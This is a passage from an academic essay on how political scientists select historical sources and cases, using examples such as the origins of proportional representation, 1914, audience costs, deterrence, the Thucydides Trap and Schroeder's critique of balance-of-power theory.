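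Some of the eight corrections that Cusack and colleagues make to Kreuzer's table look sound. The table lists the Danish Socialists as divided over proportional representation, but Kreuzer's text says they eventually supported it. Others are less convincing. The Swiss Liberals opposed the reform until a referendum introduced it in 1918, and Cusack and colleagues count them as converts because nobody seriously proposed going back. But parties often come to accept a rule they voted against, and that does not explain why the country adopted it.

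Neither side had many historians to choose from. Kreuzer found no debate among historians about the economic or political origins of electoral systems. The authors took this lack of debate as support for their theory, which implies that the change was uncontroversial, and compared it to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. But Cirone and Spirling, in *Turning History into Data*, warn that a gap in the records may mean that something did not exist or only that nobody recorded it. The same caution applies to gaps in historians' writing, since historians may simply have found electoral law dull.

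The bias Lustick described explains little of this case. Cusack's team and Kreuzer often used the same books but disagreed about how to code the evidence in them as yes or no. By 2010 political scientists had at least four explanations of why countries adopted proportional representation, based on roughly the same twenty countries, and disagreed about whether the left, the right or both had wanted it.

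### The changing history of 1914

By contrast, the choice of historian matters a great deal in theories about the First World War. Defensive realism, a branch of neorealism, holds that states mostly want security and that wars often result from fear and misjudgement. Its supporters have relied heavily on the case of 1914. In 1984 the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder argued in the same issue of *International Security* that Europe's soldiers shared a "cult of the offensive", a mistaken faith in the power of attack. Governments that shared this faith had reason to strike early and to fear that their rivals would too.

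This fitted what many historians then wrote about German expectations, as in L. L. Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973). But the German historian Fritz Fischer had already argued, in books published in 1961 and 1969, that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and were ready to go to war to do it. A theorist who treats Fischer as the authority on 1914 will find it hard to describe the war as a tragedy of mutual fear. Fischer's account suits offensive realism, the rival branch, which expects strong states to seek dominance when they have the chance.

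Theorists can also take only part of Fischer's account. He traced much of German ambition to domestic politics, particularly to elites who hoped success abroad would hold off socialism at home. Neither kind of realism gives that motive much weight. A theorist who cites Fischer on what Germany wanted but omits his explanation of why is supporting realism with an account that partly contradicts it. Van Evera also drew on Fischer for evidence of German ambitions, but attributed them to the cult of the offensive.

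In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007), the political scientist Keir Lieber argued that newer research had superseded the defensive realists' account of 1914. He drew on documents that became available after the Cold War and on historians who had used them. One was Stig Förster, who argued in 1995 that the German General Staff had largely given up believing in a short war. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the staff in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be a long struggle against a whole people. Lieber concluded that Germany's leaders understood the risks when they went to war in pursuit of dominance. If Moltke expected a long war with an uncertain outcome and pressed for it anyway, misplaced confidence in a quick victory did not cause his decision.

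Snyder replied in the same journal in 2008, arguing that defensive realism could accommodate the evidence. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon make their position hopeless, and going to war before a rival becomes stronger is a security motive, however reckless. He also argued that Moltke's doubts did not disprove a cult of the offensive, since the General Staff doubted that it could win quickly and still planned to attack. Snyder's 1984 book, *The Ideology of the Offensive*, had described German planners who persuaded themselves that what was necessary must be possible.

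Lieber was not neutral either. His book *War and the Engineers* (2005) had already argued against the idea that the balance between offensive and defensive weapons explains when wars break out, which was one of the ideas that 1914 was supposed to support. That does not make his reading wrong, but both sides preferred historians who fit their existing views.

The exchange mixes outdated history with live disagreement. In 1984, the view that German generals confidently expected a short war was widely held. By 2007, specialists had seriously undermined it, so a theorist who repeated it without qualification would have been relying on outdated history. Whether fear of Russia or a wish to dominate moved Germany's leaders was still in dispute, and Moltke's pessimism does not settle the question because it fits either motive. The damage to defensive realism therefore depends on the version. Moltke's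 pessimism seriously weakens a version in which leaders fought because they expected an easy win. It does less damage to Snyder's version, but if both a confident General Staff and a doubtful one can belong to the cult of the offensive, the staff's expectations no longer test whether the cult existed.

Within a few years of Lieber's article, Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) became the most widely discussed book on the origins of the First World War. It divided responsibility among several governments, and specialists who still held Germany chiefly responsible objected. A theorist who always followed the latest major work would have turned against defensive realism in 2007 and moved back towards it by 2013.

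### Looking for audience costs in the archives

The theory of audience costs needed a different kind of check, because its supporters had made little use of diplomatic records. In 1994 James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down will suffer politically at home, perhaps by losing an election. A rival who knows this should take the threat seriously. Fearon suggested that leaders of democracies, who answer to voters, could make more convincing threats than dictators. Supporters of the theory relied on a formal model and, later, statistical studies of international disputes.

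Marc Trachtenberg, a historian who taught in a political science department, tested the theory of audience costs against the records of about a dozen great-power crises. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), he asked whether leaders deliberately made public commitments that would be hard to abandon, whether the other side noticed, and whether that affected the outcome. He found no crisis in which this mechanism was crucial. Leaders generally preferred to stay flexible, and their rivals judged them mainly by what was at stake and by the military balance.

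The Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which France gave way to Britain over a post on the upper Nile, shows how much a conclusion can depend on how the history is interpreted. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz used it to argue that a democracy's open politics can make its threats believable, because the British opposition publicly backed the government. A more traditional explanation is that the French fleet was no match for the Royal Navy. Both accounts can fit the documents, but they differ on what persuaded France to back down, the kind of question on which historians are most likely to disagree.

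*Security Studies* printed several responses in the same year that it published Trachtenberg's article. Not all of them defended the theory. Jonathan Mercer called his "Audience Costs Are Toys". The most serious difficulty for Trachtenberg was one that Schultz had described in 2001. If leaders know that voters will punish them for backing down, they will make public threats only when they are prepared to carry them out. Their rivals will then give way, or the two sides will fight. Voters will rarely punish a leader for backing down, even if fear of punishment governs everyone's behaviour. A historian who searches for leaders whom voters punished could therefore find almost none and learn very little.

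That objection is strong against counting punished leaders, but Trachtenberg did not mainly do that. If a government gave way because it thought a democratic rival could no longer retreat, its ministers should have said so at least occasionally in their private papers. Selection does not hide that evidence, and he did not find that this reasoning played an important part. Ministers may have left it out because it was obvious, and Cirone and Spirling note that people often fail to record what everyone takes for granted. But a minister deciding whether a rival is bluffing has good reason to write down what convinces him.

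In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser checked the statistical evidence that democracies' threats work better than other states'. The datasets behind that claim contained few successful democratic threats, and few threats of any kind. Many of the entries were disputes in which neither side had made a coercive demand. When Downes and Sechser used a dataset built specifically from coercive threats, democracies did no better than other states. The choice of data changed the result without any change in how historians interpreted the events.

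Experiments make audience cost theory look stronger. Michael Tomz reported in 2007 that Americans in survey experiments disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out. Voters may well dislike empty threats even if that dislike has decided few crises between great powers. Researchers can test the dislike with surveys, but to study its effect on past crises they have only the surviving documents and other remains that Goldthorpe calls relics.

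### Medieval Europe at second hand

The economist Alexander Salter argued in 2015 that rulers in medieval Western Europe resembled shareholders. Their political authority came bundled with property rights, so they had a stake in governing well. Salter thought this helped explain why Europe developed governments that did not simply plunder their subjects. His main purpose was theoretical, but his argument requires that something like this "shareholder state" existed. Møller looked up the six authorities Salter cited for it. One was a general historian and another a legal historian, and their books dated from 1975 and 1983. Salter gave no page numbers and did not mention any disagreement among historians.

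A 2018 article by Salter and Andrew Young took up the German historian Otto Hintze's 1930 claim that medieval assemblies with two chambers resisted absolute monarchs better than those with three. They drew Hintze's argument from a 1997 book by the political scientist Thomas Ertman. For how the assemblies worked, they relied mainly on works first published in 1922, 1930, 1939 and 1975. Møller praises them for giving page numbers, and he thinks Ertman reads Hintze well and corrects a mistake about Castile. But he objects that Salter and Young never argued for relying on Ertman and took the two types of assembly "as historical givens".

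Møller's article appeared without a reply from either author, though part of a reply would have been easy to write. Møller did not show that any particular statement about medieval Europe was false, or that historians had rejected Hintze. He concluded that a reader of the two articles cannot tell whether either is the case. This is a fair criticism of their documentation, but it does not show that the theory is wrong, and a specialist might conclude that Hintze was largely right.

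Old sources are a warning sign partly because knowledge of the period has changed so fast. Møller quotes the historian Chris Wickham, who wrote in 2005 that what we can learn from archaeology about early medieval Europe had increased tenfold in a couple of decades. Second-hand sources add the risk that writers will preserve a mistake by accurately copying one another. Cirone and Spirling give the example of the Mountains of Kong, a nonexistent range that mapmakers drew across West Africa from 1798 until 1890, based on one explorer's account and later speculation. A cartographer who consulted several recent maps would have found that they agreed.

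### How common is the problem?

These checks show that the choice of sources can change what a study finds and that reviewers do not always notice, but they cannot show how often this happens. Møller chose two articles to illustrate poor practice, and Salter wrote or co-wrote both, so they are hardly independent observations. Lieber and Trachtenberg chose theories they already had reason to doubt. Scholars also have little incentive to publish a check that finds nothing wrong. Calculating a failure rate from the published checks would therefore be selecting on the dependent variable, which here means picking studies because they seemed to have the fault.

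If critics are good at picking out flawed studies to check, four checks that all find flaws are weak evidence that flaws are common. Suppose, hypothetically, that a flawed study is fifty times as likely to be checked as a sound one. If only 5 per cent of all studies were flawed, about 72 per cent of those checked would be, and four checks in a row would all find flaws more than a quarter of the time. If half of all studies were flawed, this would happen about 92 per cent of the time. Four failures therefore favour the higher rate over the lower one by only about three to one. If the critics had chosen the four studies at random, the same result would favour the higher rate by ten thousand to one.

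Kreuzer comes closest to using a fair sample, because he examined two important studies of the same question and one of them came out reasonably well, but two is a very small number. Møller says that, in his experience as an author and reviewer, the use of historians' work often seemed to be "not on the radar" of the people assessing it. If he is right, journals rarely catch this kind of mistake. That does not tell us how common such mistakes are, since sound work would also go unexamined.

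Medical researchers have checked samples of references against the works cited. In 2015 Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge combined 28 such studies and found that about a quarter of quotations in medical journals misreported their source in some way, and about 12 per cent did so seriously. Nobody appears to have done the same for political scientists' use of historians. Such a survey would find wrong facts and mistaken citations, but it would not detect the bias that worried Lustick, which can occur even when every citation is accurate.

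## How does the choice of cases bias a conclusion?

The choice of cases can bias a conclusion even when the history is sound. The usual mistake is to choose cases by their outcome. A scholar who wants to know why states form coalitions, for example, will naturally read about coalitions. Methodologists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which is the outcome the scholar wants to explain. The explanatory variable is the suspected cause.

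### The coalitions that never formed

This table uses invented numbers for a hundred hypothetical occasions on which a group of states might have formed a coalition. It records whether a threatening power was present each time.

| Invented figures | Coalition formed | No coalition | All occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menacing power present | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Menacing power absent | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |
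| Share with a menacing power | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In an invented set of 100 cases, states formed coalitions on 18 of the 90 occasions when they faced a menacing power and on 2 of the 10 when they did not. The rate is 20 per cent either way, so menace makes no difference. A scholar who reads only about the 20 coalitions finds that 18 of them faced a menacing power and concludes that menace causes coalitions. But a menacing power was present just as often when no coalition formed.

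Her evidence covers only the occasions when states formed a coalition, so it would look the same even if menace strongly affected whether they did. If a menacing power had been present on only 7 of the 80 occasions without a coalition, states would have combined on 18 of the 25 occasions with such a power and on 2 of the 75 without one.

The "no coalition" column is hard to fill from published history. Historians write books about coalitions that formed, which leave treaties, campaigns and memoirs, but a coalition that three governments vaguely considered and then dropped may leave a few dispatches and no book.

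### Losing the low scores

When an outcome comes in degrees, a scholar may study cases that differ from one another but all lie near the top of the range. The next table, also invented, shows how many states joined forces against a threat on nine occasions. The right-hand columns show what remains if the scholar studies only "major" coalitions of five or more states.

| Threat | States joining, all nine occasions | Average | States joining, major coalitions only | Average |
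|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5, 7 | 6 |
| High | 5, 7, 9 | 7 | 5, 7, 9 | 7 |

Across all nine occasions, each step up in threat adds two states to the average coalition. Among the major coalitions it adds only one, so a scholar who studied only those would think threat half as important as it is. The low-threat coalition in that group has five states, and something besides the threat must have brought them together, perhaps a rich ally paying subsidies. Leaving out the smaller coalitions keeps the low-threat cases that had such extra help and drops the ordinary ones, which makes the relationship between threat and coalition size look weaker.

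Choosing cases by their level of threat does not cause this bias. If the scholar dropped only the low-threat row, the average would still rise by two states per step, from five to seven.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, give a fuller example of the same effect. In their illustration, the line that best fits all the cases has a slope of 0.77, but the slope falls to 0.18 when they keep only cases that score 120 or more on an outcome that runs up to 200. Selecting cases this way tends to make a cause look weaker than it is when there is a single explanatory variable, and often, but not always, does so when there are several.

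The two invented tables show opposite errors. Reading only about coalitions made a factor with no effect look powerful, while reading only about large coalitions made a real cause look weak. Collier and Mahoney use "selection bias" only for the second error, the flattening. They call the first the "no-variance" problem, because the outcome is the same in every case. Many writers use one name for both, which has caused much confusion.

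Case studies can also lead a scholar to mistake a peculiarity of extreme cases for a general rule, which Collier and Mahoney call "complexification based on extreme cases". A scholar who looks closely at the low-threat coalition of five will probably discover the subsidies, and she will be right that they mattered there. She makes this mistake if she then claims that subsidies generally explain coalitions. It is an easy mistake to make when working from historians' accounts, which are usually rich in particular circumstances.

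### The dispute over method

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tried to show that choosing cases by their outcome had biased the conclusions of whole literatures in comparative politics. Her first example was the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had reached it by studying fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments had all kept unions weak.

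Geddes scored how severely each developing country repressed labour, from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence). She compared these scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as those in fast-growing ones.

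Her East Asian comparison also shows that researchers can select on the outcome indirectly. A specialist who chose countries because they were in East Asia came close to choosing them for fast growth, since economies there grew by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in that period, against 1.0 per cent in Africa.

King, Keohane and Verba were stricter in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994). They wrote that "nothing whatsoever can be learned about the causes" of an outcome from cases that all share it, and their advice on such designs was "avoid them!" A few pages later they allowed that such a study might be a useful first step towards a hypothesis.

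In the 1995 symposium in the *American Political Science Review*, Ronald Rogowski objected that some of the most admired books in comparative politics broke these rules for choosing cases, and that one well-chosen case can seriously weaken a theory. William Sheridan Allen's *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965) studied a single German town. A popular theory of the time held that extremists recruit isolated people who belong to few clubs or associations, but Allen's town was full of clubs and the Nazis did very well there. Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands similarly weakened the belief that a democracy could not be stable if its religious and social groups lived almost entirely apart.

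Rogowski was right about these books, but they do not show that comparison is unnecessary. Each theory summarized many other cases and made a definite prediction about the next one, so a single case could contradict it. Readers would have learned far less from the town Allen studied if he had started with no theory and inferred from it that clubs cause fascism, because one case is a poor basis for a new claim.

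Collier and Mahoney reviewed the argument a year later and agreed with the warning, but criticised several of the demonstrations. Selection bias from choosing only fast growers should have weakened the link between labour repression and growth, yet Geddes found a much stronger link in East Asia than elsewhere. They suspected that the difference came partly from coding and her choice of countries. For example, three of her seven East Asian countries were missing from a later comparison that she had limited to more advanced economies.

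They also questioned the entries for Chile and Argentina, which she had recorded as repressive countries with slow growth. In their view, slow growth there was a legacy of earlier crises in which labour had been unusually strong, so both countries fitted the theory. That explanation may be sound, but they singled out Chile and Argentina because these two cases did much to erase the correlation. Cusack and colleagues' reply to Kreuzer involved the same one-sided checking.

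Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's theory of revolution, which Skocpol based on France, Russia and China, against nine Latin American countries, and found that it did poorly. But Skocpol had limited her argument to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states without a colonial past, and had explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910, Bolivia in 1952 and Cuba in 1959. Geddes included all three without arguing that the limit was arbitrary.

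In an article on case selection, Geddes criticized Albert Hirschman's study of inflation in Chile, which ended with two years of unusually low inflation, for concluding that politicians had learned to control it. Her criticism went wrong partly because she quoted a passage from his book with an ellipsis in place of a sentence in which he said that the opposite reading was also possible.

The disagreement over Skocpol matters most for diplomatic history. Political scientists often have good reason to think that a cause works differently in different settings, and Collier and Mahoney accept that scholars may then prefer a narrower, more uniform set of cases, even if this adds some bias. That is reasonable if the scholar states the limit and gives reasons for it that don't depend on the result. A limit deserves much less trust if it first appears after someone finds a counterexample, but Skocpol's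 was already in the book that Geddes was testing.

### When one outcome is enough

Some claims can be tested using only cases that ended the same way. If a theorist claims that states *never* form a coalition without a menacing power, she is claiming that menace is a necessary condition. Only the two coalitions that formed without such a power can refute this, so there is no need to examine the eighty occasions when no coalition formed. The political scientist Douglas Dion made this point in *Comparative Politics* in 1998, in reply to the blanket ban on selecting cases by outcome.

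Confirming a necessary condition is harder than refuting one. Even if all twenty coalitions had formed in the face of a menacing power, the evidence for the theory might be weak. If a menacing power is present on 90 per cent of all occasions, all twenty would have one by chance about 12 per cent of the time. If one is present on only half of all occasions, the chance is less than one in a million. To judge the evidence, the theorist has to find out how common menacing powers are in general, which means also studying the occasions when no coalition formed.

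Tracing a mechanism is another sound use. A historian who finds ministers saying in private letters that they joined a coalition out of fear has good evidence of their motive on that occasion, and she doesn't need a peaceful case for comparison. Collier and Mahoney insist, however, that such work cannot correct selection bias, because studying an unusual case more closely does not make it typical. It shows that fear can lead to coalitions, but not how often equally fearful states did nothing.

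They defend studies of a single outcome on other grounds as well. A factor missing from some of the cases cannot be necessary for the outcome, so the scholar can at least eliminate it. When little is known about an outcome, a close study of one or two examples may teach her more than a broad survey in which she learns too little about each case to classify it properly. She can then test the resulting idea on other cases.

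### Which crises count as deterrence?

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking by convincing them that an attack would do them more harm than good. In 1974 Alexander George and Richard Smoke concluded from a large set of case studies, *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, that the abstract theory of deterrence was too simple to guide policy. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied in *World Politics* in 1989 that case studies like these dealt almost entirely with crises, and that a crisis is usually a sign that deterrence has already begun to fail. They complained that in hundreds of pages "the reader rarely encounters anything but deterrence failures".

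Case studies of deterrence leave out its most complete successes, in which a hostile government looks at the other side's army and never plans an attack. They can therefore make deterrence look less effective than it is, just as interviewing only burgled householders would make locks look less effective than they are.

George and Smoke answered that they wanted to explain why deterrence failed in different ways, not to compare success with failure. Sometimes an attacker moved fast to present a *fait accompli*, sometimes it made a limited probe, and sometimes it applied controlled pressure. Their cases did vary in this respect. Collier and Mahoney largely accept this answer and call the book splendid, but they also found passages where George and Smoke say that their cases expose the errors of deterrence theory. The choice of cases does matter for that claim, because a study of deterrence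 failures would be expected to turn up the complications that George and Smoke reported even if the theory were broadly right.

The obvious remedy was to collect cases where deterrence succeeded as well. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had done so in "What Makes Deterrence Work?" (*World Politics*, 1984). They looked for cases since 1900 in which one state seemed about to attack another and a third state threatened to retaliate. They found 54 and counted 31 as successes.

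Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who had written some of the case studies that Achen and Snidal criticized, reviewed Huth and Russett's list of 54 cases in 1990 and accepted only about ten. In most of the others, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack or that the supposed defender had tried to stop it. Huth and Russett defended their list in the same journal.

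The dispute is about evidence of intentions. If a state masses troops, receives a warning and does nothing further, either the warning worked or the state was only posturing. Counting every such episode as a success makes deterrence look more effective than it was. Requiring one document that records a plan to attack and another that records its abandonment creates the opposite bias by excluding successes more often than failures, because an attack itself proves the intention, which is seldom clear when no attack occurs. Historians of the same crisis may also disagree about what the attacker wanted, so the conclusion can depend on which of them a researcher relies on.

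In 1994 James Fearon identified a deeper problem, which is that states select themselves into crises. A government considering an attack can see some things in advance, such as whether its target has a powerful ally. If the ally looks committed, only a very determined attacker will go ahead. The invented figures below show how this affects a list of crises. They compare a hundred governments tempted to attack a state with a known ally and a hundred tempted to attack a state without one, where another power may or may not step in.

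| Invented figures | Target has no known ally | Target has a known ally |
|---|---|---|
| Governments tempted to attack | 100 | 100 |
| Governments that start a crisis | 100 | 30 |
| Governments that go on to attack | 30 | 20 |
| Crises that end without an attack | 70% | 33% |

In a hypothetical case where an alliance prevents seventy crises and ten wars, a scholar who studies only the crises that occur will find that deterrence works 70 per cent of the time without the alliance and only 33 per cent of the time with it. She may conclude that alliances provoke attacks. Huth and Russett reported that formal alliances were, if anything, associated with deterrence failure in their cases, and Fearon's argument can explain this without assuming that alliances are useless.

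This does not prove that alliances work, because the same pattern could appear if states sign alliances with neighbours who are already in danger. Deciding between these explanations requires data on governments that were tempted to act but did nothing, which are the hardest data to collect. But Fearon's argument implies that the case studies and the statistics both describe what happens once deterrence is already in trouble, so neither can supply a general success rate, however carefully each crisis is coded.

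### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known recent use of a list of historical cases. He asked what happens when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, with the United States and China as his subject. He named the danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian's remark that the rise of Athens, and Sparta's fear of it, made war inevitable. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File* from Harvard's Belfer Center, which Allison then directed, lists sixteen such rivalries over five hundred years and counts twelve that ended in war.

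Allison's list avoids the simplest mistake, which is to study only wars, because it includes four power shifts that ended peacefully. In an earlier study, *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler started from four wars and checked whether a shift in power had come before each. Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, objects that this ignores every shift that ended peacefully.

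In the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, Allison's team says it sought "the entire universe of cases" since 1500 rather than a sample, and that the usual problems of selection bias therefore do not arise. This is correct if the rule for including a case is clear and can be applied without knowing the outcome. A census of unhappy marriages, for example, could be biased because knowing that a couple divorced is likely to influence whether their marriage is counted as unhappy.

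Allison's team took its list of rivalries between rising and ruling powers from existing accounts rather than from its own measure of power. It used broad histories by writers such as A. J. P. Taylor, Paul Kennedy and Brendan Simms, and political scientists' studies by Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. Where accounts differed significantly, the team followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. Naming the books in advance, including the one used to settle disagreements, is better practice than Møller found in most of the studies he examined. But Gilpin's book is itself a theory of how shifts in power lead to great wars, and historians write more about rivalries that ended in fighting. The choice of sources may therefore have shaped the list of cases before the team decided which to include.

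Critics have focused on the rule for including cases. Chan (2018), in *More Than One Trap*, asks why Britain and France count as "ruling" powers in the 1990s, when a reunited Germany peacefully overtook them, even though the United States had long since outgrown all three. His later article lists peaceful overtakings that were left out. Germany's economy passed Russia's, Japan's passed those of Britain, France and Germany, and China's has since passed all five. He also lists omitted wars, including the Spanish-American War of 1898 and Western powers' nineteenth-century wars against China.

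Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, used Allison's project's own list of fourteen further candidate cases, only seven of which ended in war. The share of cases that ended in war depends heavily on which of these additions a reader accepts.

| List of cases | Cases | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's sixteen | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| With the project's fourteen candidates | 30 | 19 | 63% |
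| Allison's sixteen with Chan's nine peaceful overtakings | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| The same, with the Spanish-American War and one war against China | 27 | 14 | 52% |
| Only cases since 1950, from the list of thirty | 7 | 1 | 14% |

If each case had an independent 50 per cent chance of ending in war, twelve or more wars in sixteen cases would happen about 4 per cent of the time, and nineteen or more in thirty about 10 per cent of the time. Many social scientists would accept the first result as evidence that war is more likely than not, but most would not accept the second. Readers should not simply pick the row with the lowest figure, because Chan, like anyone else, chose his additions to make a point. For example, no one in the 1960s worried that Japan would displace Britain, so Japan's economic growth may not belong on a list of threats to a ruling power.

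People trying to follow the same criteria can still produce different lists of cases. Students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science repeated the project with the same question, method and literature, and found 21 cases where Harvard had found 16. They then dropped three from their calculation of how often war broke out, judging that those conflicts were driven by religion or dynastic succession and offered few lessons about China. That may be sensible, but the calculation depends on this choice too.

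How a single case is coded matters too. The case file begins with Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century and records "no war" because the Treaty of Tordesillas divided the new overseas lands between them in 1494. But its summary mentions that Portugal had fought Castile and Aragon for five years in the 1470s. Starting the case twenty years earlier would turn it into a war. Allison's team can reply that Spain became a serious rival only after Columbus's voyage, but the choice of starting date still decides the outcome, as Jervis warned. Here the choice went against Allison's thesis, which counts in favour of the team's honesty.

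The cases also overlap, so the twelve wars provide less evidence than twelve separate ones would. The Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, appear in three of the first four. France turned to the Ottoman sultan for help after losing to the Habsburgs in 1525, so the Habsburgs' rivalries with France and with the Ottomans were partly the same struggle. Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War after others had been fighting it for over a decade.

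Even if everyone agreed on the list, it could not show that rising powers make war more likely, because every case on it involves a rising power. Showing that would require comparing the share of these cases that ended in war with the share among pairs of great powers whose relative strength was stable. Collier and Mahoney describe this flaw as the mirror image of the no-variance problem, with the cause held constant instead of the outcome. By Levy's count, the great powers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries were at war with somebody in most years, so a pair of neighbours would probably have fought over several decades whether or not one of them was rising. China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950, when China was nowhere near matching American power.

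Hanania's main objection is that the list contains states that were already antagonists. He compares it to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, seeing how often they fight, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people there. If China grew rich without challenging the United States in East Asia, the case would not qualify for the list. So the 75 per cent figure cannot show that growth by itself leads to war.

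This is a good reason to reject a causal reading of the list, but it does less damage to a forecast. Anyone who thinks that China and the United States are already rivals needs to know how past rivals fared, and should leave out pairs that never quarrelled. The forecast has other problems, chiefly that most of the twelve wars took place before nuclear weapons existed. Hanania regards the passage of time as perhaps the most important variable that Allison left out. The last row of the table suggests why, though seven cases are too few to show how much of the change is due to nuclear weapons.

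Critics complained that sixteen cases are too few to establish a law or to be useful to social scientists. Allison replied "Agreed" in an appendix titled "Seven Straw Men", and said that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not "create a data set for statisticians". That is a fair account of what the list can support. Close study of the four rivalries that stayed peaceful might well suggest ways for governments to avoid war, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the proper total of cases is sixteen or thirty.

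But Allison had also written in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". This statistical claim rests on the count that he later said was not meant for statisticians. The Belfer Center's *Applied History* still presents twelve wars in sixteen cases as a warning to policymakers, alongside sensible cautions about treating the past as a script. The problem is at least easy to see, because Allison's team published every case with its dates and outcome and invited additions, so anyone can change the list and recalculate the figure.

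## Was the evidence for balance-of-power theory selected?

Allison's critics could recalculate his result because he had published his cases. Balance-of-power theory became influential without such a list. Its supporters usually cited the great coalitions against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany, which came to mind because they had formed. Relying on these cases alone is selecting on the dependent variable. To estimate how often states combine against a would-be hegemon, we also need to know what they did when no coalition formed, and in the years before each famous one did.

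Paul Schroeder examined this question in "Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory" (*International Security*, 1994). He taught history and political science at the University of Illinois, and in the same year he published *The Transformation of European Politics 1763–1848*, a long study of European diplomacy. Unlike most of the theorists he criticized, he could therefore judge other historians' work as a specialist.

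### What Schroeder tested

Schroeder compared several linked generalizations from Waltz's theory with European politics from 1648, when the Thirty Years' War ended, to 1945. In the theory, states have to protect themselves, which Waltz calls self-help, and this leads them to balance. All states do the same basic job, so they do not specialize. Because there is never a world government, the same strategies and outcomes keep recurring.

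He reported that threatened states often did something other than balance. Some were *hiding*, which means ignoring the threat, declaring neutrality or seeking someone else's protection. Others were *bandwagoning*, and others were *transcending*, his word for trying to end the problem permanently through an agreement on shared rules. In his view, bandwagoning was more common than balancing, especially among small states, and states that did balance had often tried something else first. He also found that states did specialize. Britain and Russia sometimes acted as holders of the balance, while weaker states served as neutrals or buffers.

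These are claims about frequency, but Schroeder supported them with a survey of episodes and did not count them.

### Three of his episodes

In 1785 Emperor Joseph II, the ruler of Austria, wanted to exchange the Austrian Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium) for Bavaria. This would have made Austria much stronger within the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of some three hundred German territories. Frederick II of Prussia organized a League of Princes to stop the exchange, which looks like ordinary balancing, but Schroeder stressed how differently the other states reacted. Some of the smallest, which could not stop either Austria or Prussia by force, appealed to the Empire's laws and tried to form a union of their own.

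A theorist could fairly count this crisis as evidence for or against balance-of-power theory, depending on whose behaviour matters. Prussia, the one great power in a position to resist Austria inside Germany, resisted. But only about fifteen rulers joined its league, so if every territory counts as a state, about one in twenty balanced.

The wars that six successive coalitions fought against France between 1793 and 1813 look like much better evidence for the theory. Schroeder emphasized what happened during and between these coalitions. Prussia made peace in 1795, and Spain changed sides the next year. Russia became Napoleon's ally in 1807, and in 1812 Austria and Prussia both sent troops to help him invade Russia. The dates of the wars allow a rough count of the years in which each great power fought France for all or part of the year.

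| Power | Years spent fighting France, 1793–1813 |
|---|---|
| Britain | About 20 of 21 |
| Austria | About 11 of 21 |
| Russia | About 7 of 21 |
| Prussia | About 6 of 21 |

The three continental powers fought France in about 24 of a possible 63 years, or 38 per cent. That supports Schroeder, though a power could balance against France in a year when it wasn't fighting. Prussia rebuilt its army after its defeat in 1807, and many theorists count rearmament as *internal balancing*, as distinct from external balancing, which relies on allies. The percentage also depends on the end date, since extending the count to 1815 would add the two campaigns that brought Napoleon down.

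The coalition against Louis XIV raises a different difficulty, because whether it counts as balancing may depend on motive. Before the War of the Spanish Succession, William III, who ruled both England and the Dutch Republic, had agreed with Louis to divide the Spanish king's lands between the claimants. Schroeder regarded this as a bargain that served British trade and empire even though it increased French power. He thought England later went to war for "imperial, colonial, and commercial gains" rather than to restore a balance. A scholar who codes by behaviour would record balancing, because England joined a large coalition against the strongest state in Europe, but one who codes by purpose and accepts Schroeder's reading would not.

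Schroeder made purpose part of the definition, which made his test fairer to the theory's claims about why states act. It also made the result depend more on his own interpretation, since historians disagree more about purposes than about who fought whom.

### The Elmans accept the history

Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, who later edited *Bridges and Boundaries*, were still doctoral students when they answered Schroeder in the same journal. *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder 1995) contains their letter and his reply. The Elmans conceded that Schroeder had provided evidence that "in the aggregate, states do not balance". They called this his main achievement, an important finding and a real problem for Waltz.

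The Elmans objected that Schroeder had treated Waltz's book as if it were the whole of neorealism. Robert Gilpin's theory, for example, describes world politics as a series of dominant powers that others rarely challenge until they stand to gain more than they would lose. Long periods of French or Russian predominance would fit this theory. Stephen Walt accepted that small states often have to bandwagon, and Randall Schweller argued that states join a stronger power to share the spoils. The Elmans concluded that most of Schroeder's episodes fitted neorealism in this broader sense, because the states he described weighed outside threats and opportunities and chose what seemed to serve them best.

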